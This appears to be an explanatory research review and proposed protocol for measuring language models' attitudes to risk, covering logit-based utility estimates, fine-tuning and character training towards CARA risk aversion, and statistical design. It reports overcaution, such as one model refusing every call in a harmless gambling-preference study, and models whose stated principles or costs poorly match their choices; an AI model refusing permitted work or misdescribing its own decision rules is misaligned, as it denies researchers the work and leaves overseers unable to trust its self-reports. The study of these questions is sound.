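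If models give risk-neutral answers because they calculate, removing the numbers should make them less neutral. Dhoot and colleagues wrote some test items that give probabilities only in words, such as "likely", and recorded how often a model chose the option that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose. Untrained Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, chose that option 97% of the time with words. With numerical probabilities, it did so 70% of the time when the decision was part of a longer document and 36% when it had to act through a software tool. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B showed the opposite pattern, choosing that option 19% of the time with words, and 26% in documents and 57% with tools when the probabilities were numerical. The comparison is rough because the items differed between tests, but calculation seems to explain neutrality better in the Gemma model than in the Qwen model.

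Even the Gemma model can give risk-neutral answers without writing out a calculation. In another test, it chose what share of a budget to put into a favourable gamble. It typically put in the whole budget, in a response only four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It might have calculated internally, or it might follow a simpler rule of taking any bet that looks good.

### Preferences in the answer probabilities

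Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios instead of asking them for prices. The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits determines the odds of one token over the other. Buchanan and Foster treated the difference between the logits for A and B as the difference in utility between the two portfolios.

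The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a positive β means risk aversion. At a temperature of 1, the odds are then

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = κ × (V_A − V_B),

where κ is how strongly the odds respond to utility. They read the scores of seven open models directly, and estimated the odds for five closed models from repeated answers. They also gave each pair with the labels swapped, which let them correct for a tendency to favour one label.

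All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Suppose an agent holds a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. To cut the standard deviation to 20%, it would accept an expected return as low as 8.4% if it had the lowest β, or 3.3% if it had the highest.

Treating the question as an exercise in expected value can't explain these results, because the prompt states the expected returns and a model would only have to pick the larger number. GPT-4o had a β of 0.007, although the models in Erdem and Ashok's study, which included GPT-4o, mostly priced simple gambles at their expected value. If GPT-4o has a single attitude to risk, at least one of the two tasks doesn't show it.

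The models may be imitating writing about investment, which is full of advice to balance return against risk. A prompt about an "annual financial portfolio" encourages a model to follow that advice. "Innate" is also a strong word for the preferences of models that developers have trained to be helpful assistants. Buchanan and Foster claim only to measure a model's default before it reasons about a choice, and they leave open whether that default persists when the model reasons for longer.

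The models also responded to features that should make no difference. When both portfolios were identical, several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the same label almost every time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does the investor no harm, because the portfolios are the same. It could still do harm when the portfolios are merely similar, and choices between similar options are used to locate an indifference point.

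Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score this on a scale where 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 0.92 and Gemma-4-31B did worst with 0.12. But the score also depends on how strongly a model's odds respond to any change in the options. An extra percentage point of expected return shifts Llama's log odds by only 0.039 and Gemma's by 1.48. If we treat each average score as a typical case, adding the third portfolio had the same effect as about 4 points of expected return for Llama and less than 2 for Gemma. By that measure, Llama's indifference point is less stable than Gemma's, even though Llama has the better score.

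### Stated principles and particular choices

If an attitude to risk governs a model's actions, the model's general statements and its particular choices should agree. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, such as whether to be risk-neutral or risk-averse when investing, and used ten paraphrases of each to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle. They then counted how often the model's choices in concrete scenarios followed the same principle. On the six items about risk, the two rates differed by an average of 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of these items, GPT-4.1's statements and choices disagreed completely.

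Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies. One published example, which isn't about risk, asks the model whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, then has it choose a partner while playing a character. A model's answer about people in general can differ from its choice for one person without contradicting it. The exact figures also need caution, because Gemini's statements and choices on one risk item differ by 31 points on one measure and by zero on another, a combination the paper's definitions don't allow.

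A study of medical decisions gives clearer evidence. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, for diagnosing the condition;
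- p × the cost of a missed illness, for ruling it out;
- the cost of deferring, whatever the patient's condition.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness has a loss of 10, and the probability of illness, p, is 20%. Diagnosing the condition then has an expected loss of 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 2. A model should defer if it assigns deferring a loss of 0.5, and diagnose the condition if it assigns deferring a loss of 1. We can therefore use a set of decisions to infer what relative losses would explain them.

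Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best fitted each model's decisions, and also asked the model what costs it would use.

| Model | Decisions that match the model's own account of its costs | Decisions that match the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the same decisions. The models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and any costs that put a low penalty on deferring will match those decisions. But the models' stated costs matched their decisions poorly even without that comparison. Choosing at random among the three options would match any rule a third of the time, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its stated costs less often than that.

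The fitted costs were not stable either. When Yamin and colleagues put each model's own probability estimate into its prompt, the models became more decisive, as if deferring now had a higher cost. The estimate contained no new evidence about the patient. A model may likewise show a different attitude to risk when the prompt states the odds of a gamble than when it has to judge them itself.

These patients were hypothetical, as were Gu and colleagues' scenarios, so the "revealed" preferences in both studies are hypothetical choices. The evidence shows that one kind of answer can fail to predict another, but it doesn't show what models do with real resources. A price for one gamble is also more specific than a principle or a general account of costs, so it may predict choices better.

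### Training a preference and looking for it

Nobody knows what attitude to risk a measurement should show in an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by training a model towards a known attitude and then testing whether the measurement shows it.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and separately towards 0.0045. On portfolios that the models had not seen in training, they measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets are within the 95% confidence intervals, but intervals calculated from their standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017 exclude both targets. The errors are small, at 13% and about 1%. Success was likely, because the training adjusted the same difference between scores that the test measures. The result shows that the method can recover a preference expressed in that format, but not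 whether the preference would appear anywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues built a harder test, called RiskAverseOOD. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would take the safe option, which gives a higher chance of a moderate prize, although the risky option has the higher expected value. Models tended to point out that such sums far exceed the world economy, so the prompts explain that the dollars stand for a correspondingly large quantity of resources.

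Before training, Qwen3-8B took the safe option in about 2% of these choices. The rate after training depended on the method:

- about 70% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked answers;
- about 70% after tie training, which is similar but includes questions where the best options are exactly equal;
- 52% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers;
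- 39% with activation steering, which adds a pattern to its internal activity.

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models but conclude that the learned caution is still too inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard. Even the best models took the risky option about a third of the time. When Dhoot and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to four newer models, the rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes ranged from 12% to 69%.

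Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to score other models' reasoning, and it scored risk-averse reasoning higher than the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. The two results are compatible, because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Together they suggest that a model could correctly identify the price a risk-averse agent would charge for a gamble without choosing as that agent would.

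### Character training

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach models the attitude without showing them any gambles in the test format. They wrote a list of first-person statements about an agent that is risk-averse about its own resources, including the CARA formula with α = 0.01. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the list in its prompt. Another copy, the student, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations, and training pushed it towards what the teacher would have written. The situations covered subjects such as personal finance and research budgets, but included no choices between two options with numerical probabilities.

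The trained students' descriptions of themselves changed along with their choices. Dhoot and colleagues showed the models statements expressing different attitudes to risk and asked whether they would say such things. Untrained Gemma-4-31B gave the risk-averse answer 51% of the time, about what it would have scored by giving every statement the same answer. The character-trained versions gave the risk-averse answer between 93% and 99% of the time.

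Tie training, by contrast, changed the same model's choices but not how it described itself. The model took the safe option in 90% of choices at medium stakes, but gave the risk-averse answer about itself only 53% of the time. Someone who only asked it about its attitude to risk would have found almost no sign of the training.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote 64 choices close to the CARA agent's indifference point to test whether students had learned the right degree of caution. In each one, the agent with α = 0.01 accepts a favourable gamble and a more cautious agent with α = 0.1 refuses it. The best Gemma-4-31B student refused all 64, although one of the statements used to train it begins, "I am risk-averse, not timid". It had chosen correctly every time in the tests with documents, tools and probabilities in words, so those tests alone would not have shown that it was too cautious.

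The teacher, the same model with the statements in its prompt, accepted all 64 gambles. The student seems to have learned the caution without the calculation that limits that caution. In the budget test, the student's typical response was two tokens long and put nothing into the gamble.

These 64 choices can only detect too much caution. A risk-neutral agent accepts every favourable gamble, and all four untrained models scored 100%. To detect too little caution, the test would need gambles just beyond the indifference point, such as the choice between an even chance of $100 and a sure $40, where the CARA agent should take the $40.

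### Answers without a menu

The budget test is the closest of these tests to a price, because the answer is an amount. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and can bet any part of it on a coin flip, where each dollar bet gains $2 on heads and is lost on tails. A CARA agent bets (ln 2)/(3α) dollars, if it has that much, which is $23 when α is 0.01 and $2.31 when α is 0.1. A risk-neutral agent bets the whole $1,000.

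Dhoot and colleagues compared each answer with the best share for each of these three agents and counted it as correct if it was closest to the share for α = 0.01. The table shows how often answers were correct by this measure.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO | Best character-trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% | 0% | 45% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 86% |
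| Gemma-4-12B | 19% | 52% | 45% | 31% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8% | 30% | 45% | 2% | 0% |

Models trained on menus of gambles often failed when they had to name an amount. After supervised fine-tuning, the two Qwen models typically gave a nine-token response that put the whole budget into the gamble. They had learned to pick the cautious option from a list, but this didn't carry over to decisions without a list.

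The highest score for a model trained on menus may be misleading. In the example with $1,000, any answer between about $13 and $511 counts as correct, so a model that always put in half would get full marks. After DPO, Qwen3.5-9B's median answer was exactly 50%, given in five tokens. An agent that really wanted to put in $500 would have an α of about 0.0005 and would price the even chance of $100 at $49.42. The character-trained Qwen students gave a median answer of 16%, much closer to the median correct share of 13%.

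### What the choices leave open about prices

An agent's choices at high stakes are weak evidence of how it would price a small gamble. In Dhoot and colleagues' item with $70,000 at risk, CARA agents with α of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 all choose the option with the smaller chance of the loss. Yet their prices for the even chance of $100 fall from $49.88 to $6.93 as α rises, and the payments needed for their cooperation differ by a factor of 1,000. A model could also get this item right without a utility function, by always taking the more likely prize.

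The tests also don't show whether a trained model would state the price that its choices imply. It might choose like the CARA agent but, when asked for a price, multiply the probability by the prize and answer $50. This is a realistic worry because the tie-trained Gemma-4-31B's training changed its choices but not its self-description. The tests also don't show whether a trained model's buying and selling prices would be equal, as they are for a CARA agent.

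A less familiar gamble, such as a 30% chance of $80, would be a better test of whether a price expresses a preference than the $100 gamble. The statements used to train the best Qwen3.8-27B student included a preference for a sure $40 over the $100 gamble, so a price just below $40 could come from memory. For the 30% chance of $80, a student that had learned the CARA preference should give a buying or selling price of about $18, while one that had gone back to multiplying the probability by the payoff would price it at $24.

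## A protocol for measuring a model's risk preferences

When a model prices an even chance of $100 at $38, the number may come from its attitude to risk, the advice it would give a cautious user, a habit of bargaining or the wording of the prompt. The protocol below changes these one at a time, so that different explanations predict different patterns of answers. Some steps come from published experiments on models, and the others are recommendations based on theory or studies of people.

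### One opening for every question

Every question begins with the same description of the model's situation:

"You are choosing for yourself, not advising anyone. You have $100 in cash. You have no other money, expect no income and cannot borrow. You can spend your money on computing time, which costs the same per hour however much you buy. A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails."

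The first sentence separates the model's attitude to its own money from its judgement about a user's money. To study the latter, a researcher can rerun the protocol with a described person in place of "you". The third sentence fixes the model's wealth, because an agent expecting a salary would be nearly risk-neutral about a $100 ticket. The fourth lets the model buy computing time at a constant price, so that caution is less likely to mean only that the model has no use for more money. It can't rule this out, since the hundredth hour of computing may be less useful than the first.

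A second set of prompts changes the balance to $1,000. Both balances are large enough for any sensible bid, because the ticket never pays more than $100. The lower balance equals the prize, so a bid of $100 could be copied from either. A few extra prompts with a balance of $130 would help to identify bids copied from the balance. With $130, an agent with logarithmic utility would pay at most $40.72 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $42.92, while the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would still have a buying and selling price of $37.99.

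The prompt should not state the gamble's expected value or show a list of sure amounts. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) did both in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, where two small open models played 400 invented people. One gamble paid $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise. The prompt gave its expected value, $130, and then seven sure amounts from $200 down to $100. The middle amount, $141.42, was above the expected value, so a model that switched halfway down the list would look risk-seeking. A model that compared each amount with $130 would also look risk-seeking, because it would switch between $141.42 and $125.99, and the midpoint of that range is above $130.

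Liu and colleagues fitted a value function to the answers that one model, Llama 3 8B, gave to the list. The function was risk-seeking for gains and almost identical for male and female characters. But when they asked the model directly, it classed 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. Its answers to the list may have depended more on the prompt's layout than on the character's taste for risk.

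### Prices, choices and probabilities

The protocol's four main questions ask for the buying price and the selling price of the ticket at each balance. Each question goes in a new conversation, because a model that has just offered $38 may repeat that number as a seller or ask for more to make a profit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also separated the two prices, but its answer scale had only eleven percentages. On a scale with steps of 10%, the logarithmic agent's prices of $38.20 and $41.42 would both become 40%, so the model should answer in dollars and cents.

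After the model gives its selling price, the experimenter asks how much money the sale would leave the model with for each outcome of the coin toss, to check that it hasn't given an issuing price instead.

Having the model make choices guards against mistaking a habit in how it names numbers for a preference. In a new conversation for each amount, the model chooses between the ticket and a sure amount of money, either of which it would receive as a gift. The first eight amounts run from $24 to $59 in steps of $5, which avoids a tie at $50. Four more amounts, $1 apart around the point where the model switches, then locate that point more precisely.

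In the last kind of question, the model gives a probability instead of a price. It states what chance of winning $100 is as good as a sure $20, $38 or $80. This is to check whether the model sets prices and probabilities by different methods.

### Order, labels and wording

The ticket comes first in half of the choices and second in the rest, and it has the label A in half of each group. Otherwise, a preference for the first option or for the letter A would look like an attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a menu could change the value a model attached to it, even in models that ranked portfolios consistently.

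The researcher also writes roughly 20 versions of the prompt before collecting any answers, and uses every version for every question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which inferred models' willingness to pay from their choices, found that paraphrasing made the estimates vary widely. Because the researcher uses the same versions for buying and selling prices, a wording that raises both by $4 does not change the gap between them. The versions must not add content that could give the model a good reason to change its answer.

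Each version needs several repeats. If the researcher turns off random sampling, as Liu and colleagues did, the repeats will add little because the model will give nearly the same answer every time.

### Questions with a right answer

A sure ticket, which pays $30 on either heads or tails, has a buying price and a selling price of $30 for any agent that prefers more money to less, whatever its wealth, utility function or loss aversion. If a model offers $27 for this ticket and asks $33, it is bargaining or reacting to the words "largest" and "smallest", and that is enough to explain a similar gap for the risky ticket. The sure ticket also exposes a model that mistakenly expects its payment back when the ticket wins, since such a model would treat the $30 as free and could bid its whole balance.

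For choices, the check is whether the model rejects a dominated option, which is worse in at least one outcome and better in none. For example, a ticket that pays $90 on heads is dominated by one that pays $100 on heads if both pay nothing on tails. Passing shows only that the model can tell more money from less. Buchanan and Foster's models almost always rejected dominated portfolios, so a failure would suggest that the model had misread the question.

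### Refusals, settings and exclusions

Refusals can distort a result even when the remaining answers look normal. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in which it had to choose for itself, even when the tokens had no use. It also refused 69% of calls in the version with a human beneficiary, and up to a third of calls for some gambles presented without a story. Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls. A researcher who dropped the refusals would be comparing all of Claude Opus 5's answers with a selected subset of Claude Opus 5.5's.

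Reporting the range of results that the refusals leave possible is safer. If a model refuses 20% of the time and takes the sure amount in 60% of its answers, it takes the sure amount in 48% of all calls. If it had answered every time, that share could have been between 48% and 68%. The record should also include the model's exact version, the date, the temperature, any system prompt and the reasoning setting. Running the protocol at the lowest and highest reasoning settings shows whether the measured preference depends on how much the model reasons.

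The researcher needs to write down the rules for excluding answers before the first call, because otherwise they could choose the rules that give the neatest result. Mikaelson and colleagues publish their rules. They drop a situation if the share of sure choices falls by more than 5 percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors as the sure amount rises. They also drop it if the estimated switching point is at either end of the list, or if the model takes the lowest sure amount or turns down the highest.

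The last of these rules makes sense when the lowest sure amount equals the gamble's worst payoff, but on a list that starts higher, it would remove the most cautious models. A CARA agent with α = 0.1 values the $100 ticket at $6.93, so it would take a sure $24 every time without being inconsistent. The researcher should keep such an agent in the data and record its value as "below $24" until the list is extended to lower amounts.

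### Predictions for four kinds of agent

The table adds the choice and probability questions to the prices worked out earlier. The loss-averse agent values every dollar equally, except that it counts losses double. It compares what each option would give it if the coin landed heads, and does the same for tails.

| Question | Risk-neutral | CARA, α = 0.01 | Logarithmic utility | Loss-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
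| Buying price, with $100 | $50 | $37.99 | $38.20 | $33.33 |
| Selling price, with $100 | $50 | $37.99 | $41.42 | $66.67 |
| Buying price, with $1,000 | $50 | $37.99 | $48.75 | $33.33 |
| Selling price, with $1,000 | $50 | $37.99 | $48.81 | $66.67 |
| Switching point in choices, with $100 | $50 | $37.99 | $41.42 | $50 |
| Switching point in choices, with $1,000 | $50 | $37.99 | $48.81 | $50 |
| Chance of $100 as good as a sure $38, with $100 | 38% | 50% | 46% | 38% or 55% |
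| Chance of $100 as good as a sure $38, with $1,000 | 38% | 50% | 39% | 38% or 55% |

The loss-averse agent gives the higher probability if it already thinks of the $38 as its own.

A model whose prices are $33 and $67 fits the last column, but loss aversion may not be the cause. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, people's price gaps were nearly unrelated to their loss aversion in gambles. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to look for another theory, and proposes one in which the forces behind the gap weaken as a transaction becomes larger, more familiar or more like a market. Multiplying the prize and the balance by 100 would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that weights losses twice as heavily as gains would still ask exactly twice what it offers, whereas under the newer theory the ratio could shrink.

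### Reading forty noisy answers

Suppose a model answers each of the four price questions ten times. These answers are invented.

| Question | Answers, in dollars | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying, with $100 | 30, 35, 35, 38, 38, 40, 40, 40, 45, 50 | $39.10 | $5.53 |
| Selling, with $100 | 35, 35, 40, 40, 40, 42, 45, 45, 50, 50 | $42.20 | $5.33 |
| Buying, with $1,000 | 40, 45, 45, 45, 48, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55 | $47.80 | $4.16 |
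| Selling, with $1,000 | 40, 45, 45, 49, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60 | $48.90 | $5.15 |

The extra $900 raises the average buying price by $8.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about $4.10 to $13.30. It raises the average selling price by $6.70, with an interval from $1.80 to $11.60. Neither interval includes zero, which counts against the three agents whose prices don't depend on wealth. At $100 of wealth, the risk-neutral agent's buying and selling prices also don't match the averages, and the loss-averse agent's selling price is more than $20 too high. All four average prices are close to the logarithmic agent's.

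The forty answers therefore rule out three of the four columns, but they do not show that the model maximises logarithmic utility. A model with a cruder rule, such as "about $40 for someone poor and about $48 for someone rich", would produce much the same means. That rule has no price gap, while the logarithmic agent has a gap of $3.22 at a wealth of $100. The observed gap is $3.10, but its interval runs from −$2.00 to $8.20, so it is consistent with both.

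### How many repeats the $3 gap needs

If answers have a standard deviation of σ and the true gap is d, the number of answers needed for each price is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d².

This gives an 80% chance of finding a gap that is significant at the 5% level. With d = $3.22, n is about 1.5σ². The invented model has a σ of about $5.43 at the lower balance, so it needs about 45 answers for each price. A model with a σ of $2 would need about 7, and one with a σ of $10 would need about 151. At a wealth of $1,000, the logarithmic agent's gap is only 6 cents, and detecting it with the invented model's σ would take more than 100,000 answers for each price. That is too many to be worth collecting. The protocol includes the higher balance to show the effect of wealth.

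The formula accounts only for noise, but rounding could also hide the gap between buying and selling prices, even in a perfectly steady model. If the logarithmic agent always rounded to the nearest $5, it would answer $40 to both questions when it has $100, and no number of repeats would separate its prices. Offers at a stated price solve this problem, because the agent with $100 would refuse both to buy the ticket for $40 and to sell it for $40.

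Repeating one wording also can't reveal the effect of that wording. Suppose the true gap varies between versions of the prompt with a standard deviation of $3. With J versions and m repeats of each, the standard error of the average gap is

√(3²/J + 2σ²/(J × m)).

Asking one version of the question 100 times for each price gives a standard error of $3.10, nearly all of which comes from the choice of version. Asking 20 versions five times each takes the same number of calls and reduces the standard error to $1.02. New wordings are therefore a much better use of calls than more repeats, until the researcher runs out of genuinely different ways to ask.

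A report should give the spread across wordings beside the mean. A reader who sees "a selling price of $42, with a standard deviation of $3 across 20 wordings" knows what to expect from a new prompt. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this, because it shrinks as the number of wordings grows, even if the price varies just as much from one wording to another.

### Fitting a curve to the choices

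The curve that Mikaelson and colleagues fit to choices can also include a term for the order of the options. With amounts in dollars, the probability of taking a sure amount c is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(c − m − k × o) / s)).

Here m is the switching point, s is the amount of noise in dollars, and o is +½ if the sure option came first and −½ if the ticket did. The coefficient k is the number of dollars by which the order of the options moves the switching point. With m = $41.42, s = $3 and no order effect, the model takes a sure $40 about 38% of the time and a sure $45 about 77% of the time.

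The probability climbs from 25% to 75% over a range of 2 × ln 3 × s, or $6.59 in this example. Mikaelson and colleagues measure the width of a switch the same way, and call it gradual if it spans at least one step of the list. When a model switches abruptly, s is too small to estimate and the data give only a range for m. For example, their interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent of 9.50 tokens runs from 9.02 to 9.98, almost the whole space between two adjacent sure amounts. In this protocol, the researcher should calculate intervals by resampling whole wordings, since answers to the same wording tend to err in the same direction.

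The noise in this curve is measured in dollars. Many economic models measure it in units of utility instead, and Buchanan and Foster warn that this can fail for agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Suppose two such agents each have $100 in cash and choose between the ticket and a sure $45. The agent with α = 0.01 prefers the $45 by 0.017 units of utility. The agent with α = 0.1 is more risk-averse and should prefer the $45 far more clearly, but the difference is only 0.000022 units. With the same noise in utility, the more risk-averse agent would seem to choose almost at random. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a different utility function.

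### Using duplicate measures to correct for error

Noise widens intervals and makes a measure look like a worse predictor than it is. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models with higher prices also bet more of a budget on a favourable gamble. Each measured price is the true price plus an error. If the standard deviation across models is $6 for the true prices and $4 for the errors, only 36/(36 + 16), or 69%, of the variance in measured prices comes from differences in true prices. If each extra dollar of true price goes with an extra $2 in bets, a simple regression of bets on measured prices will give about $1.38 instead.

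A second measure of the same preference can correct this. Call the two measured prices x₁ and x₂, and the bet y. If the errors are independent, they don't contribute to the covariance of x₂ with either x₁ or y, so

cov(x₂, y) / cov(x₂, x₁) = 72/36 = 2,

which is the true slope. Statisticians call x₂ an instrument for x₁, and *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) sets out the general result. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv brought the idea to experiments in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), where they let each measure serve as the instrument for the other and combined the two estimates. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) applied a similar correction to people's answers, with each of two risk problems as the instrument for the other. The corrected estimates were larger in every case.

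Researchers often rescale measures to have a variance of 1, and *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) shows that the ordinary correction then overcorrects. Multiplying the corrected slope by the square root of the correlation between the two measures fixes this. In the example, that factor is √0.69, or 0.83.

Independent errors are a strong assumption for language models. Two answers to the same wording share that wording's effect on the model, so the researcher would mistake part of the shared error for a true difference between models and correct too little. The second measure should use other wordings and another gamble, such as a 30% chance of $80. Even then, a model that multiplies probabilities by prizes will do so for both gambles, and the correction can't separate this calculation from a preference. The method also needs many models. With the nine that Mikaelson and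 colleagues tested, the corrected slope could be very imprecise.

### Whether any utility function fits

The predictions above cover four agents, but a model might maximise some other utility function. One test covers every utility function of final wealth, because such an agent's buying price equals its selling price once it has paid that amount. If a model with $100 offers $38.20 for the ticket, the experimenter starts a new conversation, tells the model it has the ticket and $61.80 in cash, and asks for its selling price. Any model that maximises the expected utility of final wealth will answer $38.20. The loss-averse agent fails the test because it offers $33.33 but asks $66.67. An agent that applies a utility function to changes in wealth can also fail without being incoherent. A model that always answers with the expected value will pass without having any attitude to risk.

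*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends a more general kind of test, based on theorems proving that a set of choices meets certain conditions if and only if some utility function could have produced it. If a model's choices meet these conditions, no other test on the same data could show that they violate that kind of rationality. Researchers don't have to specify in advance which utility function the model should have.

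These theorems require choices from budgets instead of stated prices. For example, a model might twice be given $100 to spend on tickets that pay $3 if a coin lands heads and tickets that pay $3 if it lands tails. The first time, heads tickets cost $1 and tails tickets cost $2, and the model buys 20 heads and 40 tails. The second time, the costs are swapped, and it buys 40 heads and 20 tails. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for $80. It has therefore shown that it prefers each combination to the other, which is impossible under any utility function that rises with money.

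The critical cost efficiency index measures the size of the failure by how far both budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. Here they would have to shrink to 80% of their value, so the score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent set of choices scores 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 experiment, but he notes that the experiment used only two goods and few budgets, and choosing consistently could be harder in richer problems. He also suggests giving the model one role throughout a set of questions, since choices made as a pensioner may not be consistent with choices made as a trader.

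A stricter test from the same paper checks whether the choices fit expected utility with some belief about the coin. A model that always spent 80% of its money on tails tickets would still pass, because it would behave exactly like an agent with logarithmic utility that thinks tails has an 80% chance. Since the prompt specifies a fair coin, a researcher should also check whether the choices fit a belief that tails has a 50% chance.

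### Whether the theory could have failed

A theory that fits a model's answers deserves little credit if it would have fitted any answers. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) measure this with a number called restrictiveness in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*. They generate many artificial patterns of answers that satisfy some basic conditions, fit the theory to each, and divide its average error by the average error of a simple baseline. A score near 0 means the theory can fit almost any such pattern.

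For example, suppose the artificial prices for the four questions are independent and equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the baseline predicts $50 every time, and we measure error by its square. CARA utility, with α free to take any value, allows any price but requires all four to be equal. Its best fit is their average, which leaves three quarters of the baseline's error, so its restrictiveness is 0.75. A theory with one buying price and one selling price, each the same at every balance, scores 0.5. A theory with a separate parameter for each question scores 0, so its perfect fit to the forty invented answers would not be evidence for it. These scores depend on the artificial patterns and would change if we allowed only prices that rise with wealth.

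Fudenberg and colleagues measure both a theory's restrictiveness and its completeness, which is how much of the predictable variation in real answers it captures. For people's certainty equivalents, a two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as the full version and much more restrictive. A researcher with a few hundred answers from a language model should start with theories that have one or two parameters, and add another only if it clearly improves predictions for wordings not used in the fitting.

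### The cost in calls

The table gives the cost for one model at one reasoning setting, with 20 wordings. When a step is marked as a recommendation, the case for it comes from theory or from experiments on people, though someone may already have tried it on a model.

| Part | Calls | Use with models |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling prices of the $100 ticket at two balances, five repeats | 400 | Tak and colleagues asked for both prices, mainly of goods; Huang and colleagues varied the balance but asked only for buying prices |
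| Choices between the ticket and 12 sure amounts at two balances | 480 | Mikaelson and colleagues, without a stated balance |
| Probability questions for three sums at two balances | 120 | Recommendation |
| Both prices of the sure $30 ticket at two balances, and a dominated option in both orders | 120 | Buchanan and Foster used dominated options; the sure ticket is a recommendation |
| Selling price with the cash left after buying, five repeats | 100 | Recommendation |
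| Both prices of a second gamble at two balances, five repeats | 400 | Recommendation, as a duplicate measure |
| Budgets of heads and tails tickets at 100 random pairs of prices | 100 | Andrews cites an experiment on GPT-3.5 |

The total is 1,720 calls, or 3,440 with two reasoning settings, not counting the follow-up question after each sale. Repeating everything for a user's money doubles the number of calls to 6,880, which is well under half of the 17,750 calls that Mikaelson and colleagues made to Opus 5.

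The smallest version worth running has 140 calls. The first 80 ask the four price questions in ten wordings, twice each. Another 20 ask for both prices of the sure $30 ticket, at the lower balance and in the same ten wordings. The last 40 offer choices between the risky ticket and two sure amounts, one $8 below the model's average selling price and one $8 above it, in both orders. If the answers are as noisy as the invented ones, this version would miss the logarithmic agent's $3 gap more often than not. It would easily detect the loss-averse agent's $33 gap, and it should detect the $10 rise in the logarithmic agent's buying price between the two balances. Dropping the sure ticket would save only 20 calls, and the researcher could then no longer tell a bargaining habit from a price gap that depends on risk.
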